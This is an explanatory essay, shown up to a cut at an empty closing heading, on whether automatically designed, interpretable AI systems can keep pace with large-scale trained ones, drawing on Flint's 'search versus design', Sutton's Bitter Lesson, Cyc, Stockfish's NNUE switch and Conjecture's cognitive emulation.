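# Automating the design of interpretable AI systems, and whether they can keep pace with large-scale machine learning

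## Search, design and what it means to keep pace

Engineers can build an AI system by writing it from parts whose workings they can explain, or by setting a numerical objective and having a computer adjust a very large mathematical function until it scores well. The strongest recent AI systems come mostly from the second method, and nobody can explain in detail how they work. The automated design of interpretable AI systems is a proposal to combine the benefits of both methods by having AI tools take over the engineer's work and build systems from explained parts, faster than any human team could. Whether such systems could perform as well as those produced by large-scale training is an open question, and people disagree partly because they measure performance in different ways.

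Alex Flint named the two methods in *Search versus design* (2020). Both produce what Flint calls an artifact, which is anything made by an engineering process, such as a bridge or a trained network. Search evaluates many candidates, or adjusts a single candidate step by step, and keeps what scores best. Design builds the artifact from understood parts and produces an account of how the artifact works.

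### How training builds a system

A neural network is a function made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the results and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. A network might take the pixel values of a photograph, pass them through many layers of these units, and output a probability that the photograph shows a cat. A large network has billions of weights, and their values determine what it does.

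A training program sets those values automatically. It runs the network on examples and computes a loss, a single number for how far the outputs are from the correct ones. It then calculates how much a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. The list of these slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, w ← w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss and η is a small step size. The program repeats this process, often millions of times.

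In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards instead of copying correct answers. It acts in an environment, such as a game, and receives a reward, such as a point for winning. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The rule that turns situations into actions is called the policy, and it is now usually a neural network.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. With enough text and computing power, such models produce usable prose and code. In a coding agent, a language model repeatedly writes a program, runs it, and uses the errors or the score to revise it, with little human help. Flint wrote before such tools existed. They complicate his division because the model inside the agent comes from search, but it writes ordinary code, which may have named parts and documentation like any engineer's.

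### Design as construction and factorization

In Flint's model, design alternates between two phases. Construction puts the available materials together until something works. Factorization reorganizes the result into pieces that a person can describe briefly. A programmer who writes two hundred lines inside one function is constructing. When she moves forty of those lines into their own function and writes a sentence describing what it does, she is factorizing. She can then remember the sentence instead of the forty lines.

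Flint kept a log of his own work to see whether his theory fitted it. Over about five hours he wrote a small tool for setting up projects on Google's cloud service, stopping every ten minutes to note what he was doing. Most of the work was construction, though he factored out one piece, a loop that checks whether a new project is ready and gives up after a time limit. At one point the service returned an error code that by convention signals a permissions problem. He spent a while repairing the permissions before he found, by trying things, that the service returns the same code for a project that does not exist. His account of the service had been simple but wrong, and he discovered this only by running the code. Flint presents the notes as informal, and because they cover one small project and record only his own work, they illustrate his theory more than they test it.

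Flint uses the word "story" for the sentence that lets a programmer forget the forty lines. A helpful story is both simple and accurate. By simple, he means easy for a person to grasp, which is not the same as short. People readily understand a set of linked database tables but struggle with rings in abstract algebra, even though the definition of a ring is compact. By accurate, he means that someone can treat the artifact as though it were as simple as the story without being harmed or surprised, which takes more than correct predictions. The story should also help a person use the artifact to build something larger.

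An artifact together with a helpful story is an abstraction layer. For example, programmers can use a database knowing that one command adds a row to a table and another fetches it back, without knowing where the bits are stored in memory. Flint defines a comprehensible artifact recursively, as an abstraction layer whose parts are themselves comprehensible artifacts, with only a limited amount of construction, which he calls "glue", between the parts and the whole. A car meets the definition because the driver has a story about the car, the mechanic has one about the engine, and the engine's parts have stories of their own. A network that labels photographs as cats or dogs is an abstraction layer, since it has a helpful story (photograph in, label out), but it doesn't meet the definition because nobody knows how to divide its interior into parts that also have stories.

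Without the limit on glue, almost any system would meet the definition. As one reader commented on the essay, every neural network is built from parts that anyone can understand, namely multiplication, addition and a simple rule. The difficulty lies in the millions of connections between those parts and the behavior of the whole, which no story covers. With the limit, a person can check an artifact one layer at a time. If each joint combines ten parts, six layers are enough for a million elementary pieces. The person never has to consider more than ten parts at once, but there are still about 111,000 joints to inspect. Flint doesn't quantify how much glue is too much, so borderline cases remain unresolved.

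On this model, search is construction without factorization. Training repeatedly scores a network and adjusts its weights. It never rearranges the network into describable pieces, and it doesn't need to, because the score does not depend on whether anyone can describe the result. Flint also argues that most valid Python programs are too tangled to pass a code review, and he presumes that most networks are similarly tangled inside. If so, a process that selects only for score will almost always produce a tangled network. Even if training began with a well-organized network, each gradient step would probably move it further from the small region where such networks lie.

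Flint offers no measurement for that last step, and several readers disputed it. They pointed out that evolution is also a search process, yet animals have guts, bones and muscles with recognizable jobs. One expected deep learning to produce modular networks too, because search makes faster progress when it can change one part without disturbing the rest. Flint agreed about the modularity but replied that it is only part of what comprehension requires. Trees are modular, yet people have spent centuries working out how they function, because evolution produced the parts without an explanation of what they do.

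### The sorting example

Flint's example of a sorting program shows most clearly why the account should matter. An engineer needs a program that sorts lists of integers, and a single wrong output would kill many living beings. The engineer knows no sorting algorithms, and can either train a network or write a program from scratch. Conditions for training the network are nearly ideal, because training examples are unlimited, the right answer is always clear, and the engineer knows exactly what inputs are possible. Suppose the trained network then sorts every test list correctly.

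If the test lists are a random sample of the lists the network will sort in use, then after n independent tests without an error, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Three million tests without an error therefore put the rate below about one in a million. That is reassuring for a thousand sorts, but it still allows up to about a thousand errors in a billion. The bound also doesn't cover lists longer than those in the sample, or integers larger than those tested. A network whose weights implement a general sorting procedure and a network that fails on lists ten times as long could both pass the same tests.

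A short program can sort integers by starting with an empty output list and inserting each input integer just before the first larger number in the output, or at the end if there is none. An empty list is in order, and each insertion keeps the output in order, so the program correctly sorts lists of any length, including lists longer than any that a computer has ever sorted. This argument assumes that the layers underneath work, for example that the machine compares integers correctly and has enough memory, but someone can check the explanations of those layers in the same way.

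Flint says that to analyze the network, he would study the weights in each layer, watch integers pass through, write fragments of pseudocode for larger and larger pieces, and finally check whether the procedure he had reconstructed sorts. This would yield the same kind of argument as for the written program, but would take far more labor. Another reader raised the possibility of code that no person understands but that comes with a formal proof of correctness. That would be enough for sorting, because we can state exactly what a sorted list is, but nobody has a comparable definition for a photograph of a cat. Flint also admits that the written program was bound to do better because sorting has a known direct solution.

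Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind who writes the Alignment Newsletter, thought the example proved less than it seemed. He would choose the network over a human sorter if it had passed several million tests and would be used on the same kind of lists. His main complaint was that the example relies on an artificial demand that the output be perfect or many people die, which seldom holds even for the AI systems that safety researchers worry about. If a person did the sorting instead, the sensible reaction would be to ask why anyone built a system that depends on a person sorting perfectly, when nuclear plants and factories already run on fallible people.

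Flint gave up the perfect sorter but replied that some properties, which he called invariants, do have to hold at every step. For example, no action of an advanced AI system should push the temperature of the atmosphere outside the range that people can survive. The right invariant might instead be a condition on the internal mechanism that generates the actions. In either case, external tests cannot establish that the invariant always holds, so somebody has to examine the system's internals. Shah agreed that such guarantees would be welcome and that the standard should rise as people hand more decisions to AI systems. He doubted that the danger would come from a single output breaking a tight constraint. He expected a vaguer problem, in which a system's motivation changes in some odd situation or drifts as the world changes. The same can happen to a human assistant whom one would still be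 very glad to have.

Shah seems right that good engineering can absorb random errors, but it has a harder time with errors that share a cause. A thousand copies of the sorting network have the same weights and will all fail on the same long list, so checking one copy against another won't catch the error. An argument from the parts does help there, but this is a narrower case for design than Flint's original one.

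### Explanations built in and explanations added later

An interpretable model is one whose actual workings a person can follow. Flint reproduces a short rule list that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. These rules are the whole model, so anyone can work out a prediction by hand, and can also object that the first rule uses only age and sex. A person can't follow the workings of a black-box model, such as a large neural network, in this way.

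A post-hoc explanation is an account fitted to a model after training. One common method assigns each input a share of the prediction, so that the shares add up to the prediction. Another trains a smaller, simpler model to imitate the large one, but the imitation can match the large model's outputs without working the same way. For example, an analyst might offer the insertion program above as an explanation of the sorting network because the two agree on every test list. The explanation could still be false, since the argument about longer lists applies only to the program.

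The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes, and Flint agrees. But he thinks people don't need to understand a model on sight, as they would a hammer. It is enough that they can understand it with a good manual, as they would a 3D printer. He envisions engineers writing the manual while they build the model, and changing the model where the manual gets hard to write.

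### AlphaZero and MuZero as mixtures

Few real systems belong wholly to one method. Game-playing programs are a good example, although in that field "search" means looking ahead through possible moves. "Lookahead" is a better word for it here, because people typically designed the procedure.

The 2016 version of the chess program Stockfish is near the design end. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish scored a position s using features that experts had devised, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. It multiplied each feature by a weight and added the results, v = φ(s)ᵀw. A lookahead procedure with many chess-specific shortcuts then used these scores to choose a move. However, Stockfish's developers set the weights partly by automatic tuning, which is a small amount of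 search.

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that the same paper introduced, takes more from search. People supplied the rules of the game, the layout of the network and the lookahead procedure, a general method called Monte Carlo tree search that follows many imagined continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. Gradient descent supplied the judgment. The network takes in a position and puts out p, a probability for each move, and v, a forecast of the result. It starts with random weights and plays against itself, and training lowers the loss

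l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win), π is the spread of moves that the lookahead settled on, θ stands for the weights, and c sets a penalty on large ones. The first term punishes bad forecasts. The second pulls the network's immediate preferences toward the moves that looked best after lookahead, so a designed component provides the training signal for the learned one.

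Two years later, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that looks ahead using a learned model instead of the rules of the game. Training produces three functions: one turns the board into a list of numbers called the hidden state, a second takes a hidden state and a possible move and gives the next hidden state and any reward, and a third gives move probabilities and a forecast. Nothing requires a hidden state to correspond to any actual board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Its lookahead procedure is still interpretable, but the contents are harder to interpret, because someone who inspects AlphaZero's lookahead finds chess positions at every branch, while someone who inspects MuZero's finds numbers with no assigned meaning.

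In an online discussion of these programs, one participant argued that the advantage of search depends on the level at which it is applied. Go programs with no learning lose badly to those with some, but learning the rules as well brings only a modest gain. Flint welcomed the description of AlphaZero as a hybrid. Another participant objected that by this reasoning nearly everything is a hybrid, including OpenAI Five, the system that defeated the world champions at the video game Dota 2, since people had designed the algorithm that trained it. The first participant agreed, and said that only biological evolution is search at every level. The terms "search" and "design" therefore suit components better than whole systems. One can ask how any component came to be as it is, and whether anybody has an accurate story about it.

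### Four measures of keeping pace

For designed systems, keeping pace with systems that come from search may mean matching their score with equal data, their score with equal total compute, their best score at any budget, or their range of tasks.

Comparing systems at equal data means giving them the same number of training examples or, in reinforcement learning, the same number of environment steps. The best score at any budget ignores the resources used to reach it. The results Schrittwieser and colleagues collected on 57 Atari games show how much these two measures can differ. The scores are medians across the games, relative to human testers.

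| Program | Frames of play in training | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Ape-X | 22.8 billion | 434.1% |
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1920.6% |
| MuZero | 20.0 billion | 2041.1% |
| Rainbow | 200 million | 231.1% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731.1% |

All six programs come from search, so the table gives no direct evidence about design. But LASER and Ape-X have practically the same score, although Ape-X used 114 times as much play. MuZero Reanalyze, a version of MuZero that gets more out of old games, leads the programs that had 200 million frames, but on best score it falls far behind R2D2, which had nearly 190 times as many. A hand-written program can show an even larger difference between how well it does with little data and how well it does eventually. Its author puts in knowledge that a network would have to learn from experience, which saves data at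 the start, but the program may stop improving when the author runs out of ideas.

Total compute is all the calculation that went into a system, and clock time is a poor guide to it. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but during those hours Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialized chips to generate games. That comes to about 20,000 chip-hours, not counting the 64 other chips that trained the network. For a program that a coding agent writes, total compute should include every call to the language model, though whether it should also include a share of the model's own training is debatable. Total compute excludes human labor, such as the decades of expert refinement behind Stockfish's features.

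Range of tasks can mean the range of a method or of a single finished system. AlphaZero's method covers Go, chess and shogi, but the team trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. MuZero's method also covers Atari games. A large language model handles many tasks with a single set of weights, and few written programs attempt anything similar. The insertion program needs no training data, takes very little computation to run and never makes a mistake, so no network can beat it on the first three measures, but it can only sort.

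## The view that scaled search will stay ahead

People who expect search to stay ahead think large-scale search will produce the best systems for tasks that nobody knows how to specify exactly, such as recognizing speech, and they expect cheaper computing to widen the lead. They can still accept that a written program is the best way to sort integers. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for this view in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In an online exchange with Flint a year later, one participant summarized the history of AI by saying that very smart people spent a long time trying to engineer sophisticated systems without search, and that it went badly until they began using search on a very large scale. Flint thought this was a fair summary of the past twenty years but said there were many exceptions.

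### Sutton's argument

Sutton starts from the price of computing, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers usually plan as though their computing power were fixed, in which case the best way to improve a system is to build in what people know about the task. But if the price halves every two years, the same budget buys about 2.8 times as much computing after three years and about 1,000 times as much after twenty, so a method that can't use the extra computing will fall behind one that can.

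Sutton thinks that building in knowledge conflicts in practice with exploiting more computing, although a researcher could in principle do both. His reasons are that time spent on one is lost to the other and that researchers get attached to their approach. Built-in knowledge also tends to complicate a program, which makes general methods harder to apply to it. He says that built-in knowledge has repeatedly helped at first, but that progress then levelled off and somebody eventually got much further by scaling up computation.

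His first example is chess. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive lookahead, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode a human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later, with learning from self-play as well as lookahead. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defense research agency, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs to find edges and simple solid shapes. They later replaced these with neural networks that build in little more than convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image.

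Sutton concludes that AI researchers should prefer search and learning, the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computing. He also concludes that the contents of minds, such as ideas about space or objects, are too complex for anyone to write down, and that researchers should build only the methods that discover them.

Sutton uses "search" to mean working through possibilities, such as moves and countermoves, while Flint uses it more broadly to include learning. The 1997 chess program searched in Sutton's sense, but people wrote its lookahead procedure, and Sutton himself says that learning played no big role in it. It was a fairly simple designed program that used a great deal of computing to beat more complicated designed programs. Its success counts against built-in knowledge but hardly against design in Flint's sense. Go, speech and vision are better evidence against design,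 because learned components replaced hand-written ones in those fields.

Sutton chose his own examples and gives no scores or computing budgets for them. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* mentions two later studies whose findings agree with his. One reviewed twenty years of papers from a computer vision conference. The other found that general techniques for stabilizing gradient-based training helped reinforcement learning much more than improvements designed specifically for it, but that study compared only ways of training networks. Sutton's claim is about the best score achievable as computing budgets grow. He says that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, so a designed program that wins with little data wouldn't contradict him.

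### Expert systems and Cyc

Expert systems were the most direct attempt to build human knowledge into AI. They applied if-then rules that programmers collected from specialists. An early one, Dendral, worked out a molecule's structure from measurements of its fragments, using chemists' rules about which bonds are likely to break. Anyone with the right training can read such a rule and object to it.

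Collecting the rules was slow because someone had to question the specialists and turn their answers into code. Keeping the rules consistent was also hard. Ten thousand rules form about 50 million pairs, and a new rule can conflict with any of the old ones. People had to do this work for decades, though coding agents may now reduce it. A later DARPA program on large knowledge bases succeeded mainly in directing further research to what the field calls the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

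Most builders coped by keeping each system narrow, but in 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down the common sense that people bring to every subject. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how the staff would take a sentence such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and ask what a reader must know to see whose head is wet. One answer is that horses have heads and barns don't. The staff would generalize this to "animals have heads", write it in formal logic, check it by hand and enter it. A single rule about the classification of living things let Cyc infer that a moose is not a mouse, and saved the staff from writing on the order of a hundred million separate rules.

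Cyc can list every step behind an answer and the source of every rule it used, which is more than anyone can get from a large neural network. But writing the rules never became much faster. Lenat reported in *CYC*, a 1995 article, that a person-century of effort had produced about a million hand-written axioms, or roughly 10,000 per person-year. Liu's obituary for the project, *Cyc*, gives totals of 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or about 15,000 rules per person-year at about seven dollars each. These figures are round and may not count the same things. Even so, output per person rose by perhaps half in roughly three decades, while computing would have become more than 10,000 times cheaper at the halving rate above. Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, could not simply hire more people to go faster. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally got less done in total,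 partly because their work was less coherent.

Cyc's reasoning also depended more and more on special cases. Its designers had hoped for a fast general procedure that could draw conclusions from any of its rules, but they ended up writing specialized reasoners for tasks such as balancing chemical equations. The number of these reasoners grew from 20 in 1989 to more than 1,100. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the designers asked human experts how they avoided the long chain of reasoning, and often wrote another reasoner based on the answer. They kept the general procedure as a last resort until Lenat noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and run out of time, and he switched it off. This is awkward for Sutton as well as for Lenat, because the procedure was general and could use any amount of computing, yet it failed. Evidently a method must also get useful results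 from the computing it uses.

Liu concludes that Cyc failed, with no evidence of general intelligence after forty years. Cycorp did find customers, but its staff had to interview experts and read documents again for each new use. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a tool for spotting insider trading, which flagged one possible case because an organizational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other.

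*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc may instead have had little influence because it was a closed system. This is a reasonable explanation. Outsiders couldn't improve Cyc, and it never took part in public benchmarks, so nobody can place it on any of the four measures of keeping pace. Cyc is good evidence that people can't write common sense down fast enough, but weaker evidence that a system couldn't run on written common sense if something else wrote it.

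### Stockfish's evaluation

Chess gives a cleaner comparison, because Stockfish's developers could replace a hand-written component with a learned one without changing the lookahead. Until August 2020, the program judged positions using the expert-devised features that Silver and colleagues described. The developers then added a neural network called NNUE, which takes basic facts about the position as input. They trained it on millions of positions that moderate-depth lookahead had already evaluated. It runs quickly on ordinary processors because a typical move changes only part of the calculation.

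Chess players measure strength in Elo points. If one player is rated d points above another, its expected share of the points is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. In Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the developers reported a match of 60,000 fast games between the two versions. The network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. That is 63% of the points, or a lead of about 93 Elo. In a second match, with twice the thinking time and eight processor threads, it led by about 89.

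At first the written evaluation was still useful because it was faster than the network, though less accurate, and speed mattered more in positions where one side was far ahead in material. The developers therefore made a hybrid that used the network only for fairly balanced positions, which gained 20 Elo according to *Stockfish NNUE*. By the summer of 2023 nearly all of that benefit had gone. In three tests of 100,000 games each, the developers found that deleting the written evaluation weakened Stockfish by only about 2 Elo. According to their explanation, reproduced in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, they had kept the code partly in the hope that it would lead to improvements in the network or the lookahead, but it hadn't. They thought it was probably the best evaluation of its kind, but it made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code and was no longer worth maintaining.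 Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it, and a second, faster network took over the lopsided positions.

Stockfish's wiki, quoted in the Lichess post *SF wiki exploration*, puts the old evaluation about 250 Elo behind the network. With that gap, the network would take about 81% of the points. The developers stopped changing the written code when they adopted the network, so the gap's growth from 90 to 250 Elo doesn't show that design kept falling behind. The earlier 90-Elo result is the fairer comparison. In it, a newly added network beat an evaluation that experts had refined for years. Both versions had the same amount of time, so the result already accounts for the network's slower calculation. It doesn't account for the resources used in training, which have since grown. For Stockfish 18, the developers can train networks on more than 100 billion positions scored by Lc0, another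 chess program built around a neural network.

People still design much of Stockfish. Version 18 is up to 46 Elo stronger than version 17, and its developers credit both a new kind of input that helps the network detect threatened pieces and a heavily refined lookahead procedure. A trained network now evaluates positions, the part experts had found hardest to put into words, but the lookahead procedure that uses those evaluations is still ordinary code.

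### Self-driving cars

In the 2020 exchange, Flint gave self-driving cars as one of his exceptions. He described their software as highly design-oriented, with search used only for perception and parts of planning. Developers have since come to rely more on training. Version 12 of Tesla's driver-assistance software, which reached customers in 2024, replaced hand-written code for city driving with a single network trained on video. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described a more mixed system in late 2025. It relies mainly on a large trained model, but the model also produces outputs that engineers can read, such as objects and lanes.

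These changes go in the direction Sutton would expect. They are weaker evidence than the Stockfish matches, though, because each company also changed its data, its computers and much else over the same years, so we can't tell how much replacing a particular piece of code with a network improved the driving.

### What a system learns after people build it

The historical cases are about performance, but Steven Byrnes, who studies AI designs modeled on the brain, gave a reason to doubt that design would deliver understanding even if it performed well. Suppose engineers build a general AI system and understand every part of it, which Byrnes thinks may well be possible. If the system then reads a book and learns properly, its learning algorithm finds ideas that nobody put there, through a kind of search. This brings the system closer to a black box, and it would have read a great many books by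 the time it knew as much as an educated adult. Likewise, the update rule in ordinary training is short and readable, but the weights it produces are not.

Flint replied that he wanted people to design the basic architecture, but he accepted that the finished system would probably use search to make sense of what it observes. Byrnes answered that he spends most of his time on an architecture whose learning algorithm is written by hand and easy to read, and that the safety problems are still very hard, though an unreadable algorithm would make them worse.

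Byrnes is right that a system which learns will contain things that nobody designed, but people may still be able to read them. Cyc's rules are in a formal language. A person would need about 250 working years to read all 30 million at one minute each, but Cyc can retrieve just the ones behind a given answer. However, Cyc's rules are readable only because its staff wrote them that way. To overcome Byrnes's objection, a machine would have to turn what it reads into parts with accurate explanations, without learning much less than a network would. Sutton's view of minds as endlessly complex is a reason to expect that some of what the machine learned would not fit into such parts.

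### Whether the labels mean anything

John Wentworth, another safety researcher, questioned whether the designed alternatives were readable to begin with. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, he takes a standard example from the work of Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causal models. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs. Either can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. Written as probabilities, the model is

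P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | sprinkler, rain) × P(slippery | wet)

where the bar means "given". With four seasons and yes-or-no answers for the rest, 17 numbers determine the whole model.

Wentworth points out that a model with variables labeled "sprinkler" and "rain" looks completely transparent, but its calculations don't use those words. If someone replaces them with random strings, the model produces the same numbers, but a reader can no longer tell what it is about. The same diagram could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how those affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. For Wentworth, interpreting a model means finding out what its internal parts correspond to in the world. A programmer can name a variable "tree", but checking that it tracks trees is no easier than checking what a neuron in a network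 tracks. He considers the success of deep learning somewhat lucky, because nobody is tempted to think that an unlabeled neuron's meaning is obvious.

The error code that misled Flint about his cloud project is a small example of the same problem. In his terms, a label is a very short story, and it can be simple but inaccurate.

The argument has less force where a program's correctness doesn't depend on the outside world. The insertion program still sorts if every variable is renamed, and the proof that it sorts still holds. Size also affects whether people can interpret a model. One reviewer of Wentworth's post agreed with his main point but thought the title too strong. A causal model with 5 unlabeled parameters is easier to interpret than a network that needs 5,000 for the same job, but a person can't interpret either if they need a trillion and a quadrillion. The reviewer expected causal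 models to have billions of unlabeled parts if scaled up to general intelligence. Another commenter added that a model stays small only when people already understand the process well, or when the data are too noisy to support anything more detailed.

Wentworth therefore gives good reason not to call a system interpretable just because its parts have names. Someone also has to test whether the names are accurate. This can still be easier in designed systems, because an engineer can trace the variable called "wet" back through the code to a moisture sensor. That advantage shrinks when a trained network sets the variable, as it would if the system had to recognize a wet sidewalk from a camera image.

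### What changes if machines do the designing

In nearly all of these cases the designers were people, and their labor did not get cheaper as computing did. Sutton's argument depends on that gap. If AI tools wrote and checked the parts, design would also get faster as computing got cheaper. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who took part in the exchange with Flint, said in 2020 that search was badly outperforming design in AI, and that the main reason for optimism about design was that AI systems might become the designers. He said it was completely unclear whether that would be enough to beat search.

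Lenat had tried something similar in 1976 with his Automated Mathematician, which began with 115 concepts and about 250 rules of thumb for inventing new ones. It reportedly rediscovered prime numbers and a famous conjecture about them before it stopped producing interesting results. Lenat blamed its fixed stock of rules, so he gave its successor, Eurisko, the ability to invent rules as well. In 1981 Eurisko helped him win a tournament in which players designed fleets of imaginary warships, and he credited the program with 40% of the win and himself with the rest. Eurisko eventually stopped producing interesting results too. Lenat decided that such a program needed a vast store of common sense, which led him to Cyc.

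Language models have since learned much of this common sense by training on text, so an automated designer built on one may not stall where Eurisko did. But its abilities would come from the method that Sutton recommends, even if everything it designed were readable.

Flint's broader reply to the argument from the history of AI is that AI is unusual among technologies. People designed airplanes, railroads and microwave ovens from an understanding of their parts, perhaps with some search for particular components. He compares machine learning to a chopstick factory where one department makes sticks of various shapes and another sends back only scores, which nobody would consider a normal way to make chopsticks.

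Another participant objected that a brain is far more complex than anything people have engineered, so success with airplanes may not carry over. Flint's own explanation for the rise of machine learning is that, for many tasks, a good solution is easier to recognize than to design. Wings are different, because engineers can say what a wing has to do and have theories that connect its shape to its lift. They have no such theory for recognizing cats in photographs, although almost anyone can label the photographs. Airplanes are thus a good precedent for the parts of an AI system whose job someone can state exactly, such as the lookahead in Stockfish, but a poor one for the parts that have to recognize things.

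## The view that design itself should be automated

People who hold this view can accept much of Sutton's explanation of why search pulled ahead. They conclude that somebody should find a way for design to benefit from cheaper computing too. Flint proposed this in *Search versus design*, several years before coding agents made it practical to try.

### Flint's third option

Flint argues that search is fast, and gets faster as computing gets cheaper, but produces systems that people have little basis for trusting. Design, he says, can produce trustworthy systems, but only at the pace of human thought. He compares this with aviation, where the American regulator approves a new aircraft based on both test results and the manufacturer's explanation of how each subsystem works. The maker of a large neural network can supply test results but not that kind of explanation. Flint expected companies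 to deploy such systems anyway, because so much money is at stake.

Flint saw two responses among AI safety researchers. Some were trying to rescue search, for example by having powerful AI systems criticize each other's claims in front of a human judge. Others, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted to put as much human thought as possible into design. Flint wished both groups well and suggested a third option, which was to build computer systems that could do all or part of the design work.

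An automated designer of this kind would have to produce the artifact and its story together, like Flint's engineers, who write the manual while they build the model. It could then reject a part that performs well but is hard to describe, and use one that is easier to explain. This may limit performance, because the designer chooses only among artifacts with a helpful story, and the best of these can at most match the best artifact overall. In practice, though, no search finds the best artifact overall, so the designer could still outperform an unrestricted search by exploring more promising designs.

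Flint suggested three places to start. Researchers could modify existing machine learning methods to produce stories along with artifacts, study engineers at work and automate some or all of their labor, or start from an idea nobody has had yet. He presented the essay as a call for research because nobody knew how to automate design, or even quite what design is.

One attempt along the first route had already disappointed Flint. Mike Wu and colleagues trained networks for medical diagnosis using a penalty that made their outputs easy to imitate with a decision tree, which is a chart of simple questions leading to an answer. On one task, the tree and the network agreed on about 85–90% of test cases. But the penalty affected only the network's outputs, so its interior didn't work like the tree, and the tree was no help when the two disagreed. In a later discussion, Flint also agreed that a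 plain search over pairs of artifacts and stories would fail because it had no way to determine which stories were true. He wanted a process that builds the artifact piece by piece and the story alongside it.

### Why factorization is hard to automate

Flint found factorization the most mysterious part of design. He asks how a machine could find the natural joints in a messy piece of construction, but says little about why this is hard. His model suggests one reason. A programmer can check construction by running the program, but she learns almost nothing this way about whether she has divided it well. Suppose she wants to split a 200-line program into five consecutive functions. She has to choose four of the 199 gaps between lines, which she can do in about 63 million ways. If each function passes the right values to the next, all these versions give the same output. The best one depends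 on what people find easy to understand and what they will want to build next.

Flint describes software companies that divide a system into parts before building anything. This tends to fail because the engineers don't yet understand the problem, so the stories behind their divisions are inaccurate. But if they wait too long to divide the system, they end up with tangled code and have to work by trial and error. An automated designer would therefore need to judge when to stop building and reorganize.

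An automated designer would also need to cope with a vague goal. Flint decided on the layout of his cloud tool's configuration file as he wrote the code to read it, and decided how to handle a missing billing account only when he reached that step. A search needs its objective at the start, but an automated designer that worked as Flint did would have to refine the objective along the way, probably by asking somebody what they want.

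### MIRI and cognitive emulation

MIRI's researchers, as Flint understood them, were looking for a foundational theory of intelligent agency despite slow progress. Such a theory could help an automated designer as a theory of lift helps a wing designer, but people would still have to find it at human speed. Christiano had described MIRI's perspective as hoping to find some other way to produce powerful AI. Flint thought this was a strange way to describe design, the method behind nearly every other technology. Christiano conceded that his description might have been unfair, but said that "design" is basically another word for finding some way to do it, and that AI has no history of competitive designs to imitate.

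Conjecture, a London startup founded in 2022, had a plan closer to Flint's. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposed building AI systems from simpler parts that follow human patterns of reasoning, so that a system would be good at chess for the same reasons people are. The company used "Magic" to mean any computation that works without anyone knowing why. Its engineers would use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where it was, much as Rust programmers must mark code as "unsafe" when the usual guarantees about memory don't apply. A part could still contain a neural network, provided that the part's description covered everything that happened inside it, which is close to what Flint means by an accurate story.

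The two proposals differ in their performance goals. Flint wanted automated design to compete with search, while Conjecture wanted to keep its systems within roughly human abilities so that people could predict what they would do. Conjecture conceded that this was a slower path to general AI. It noted that Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov in 1997, needed far more custom human work than AlphaZero and was much weaker. Conjecture therefore accepted something like Sutton's view of performance and defended its approach on safety grounds.

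Five months later, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) came closer to automated design. It described a "meta-system", with a person in the loop, that could build a module for any task a human can do. The modules would form a growing library and use language models sparingly. Neither document reports a test of such a system. In the first, the company said it was withholding most technical details because other developers were racing to build powerful AI. One reader of Conjecture's proposal objected that a small organization does most good by making components that others can use, but this plan would be worthwhile only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful. Another replied that it was good for the plan to be very different from other approaches because so little is known about making AI safe.

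In December 2024 Conjecture published a roadmap for what it now called "Cognitive Software". Its founder, Connor Leahy, led the company until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI, according to Wikipedia. His move doesn't show whether the method worked. Without published scores, cognitive emulation remains a proposal for building interpretable systems, with no evidence on whether they can keep pace with large-scale machine learning.

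### Is "design" one thing?

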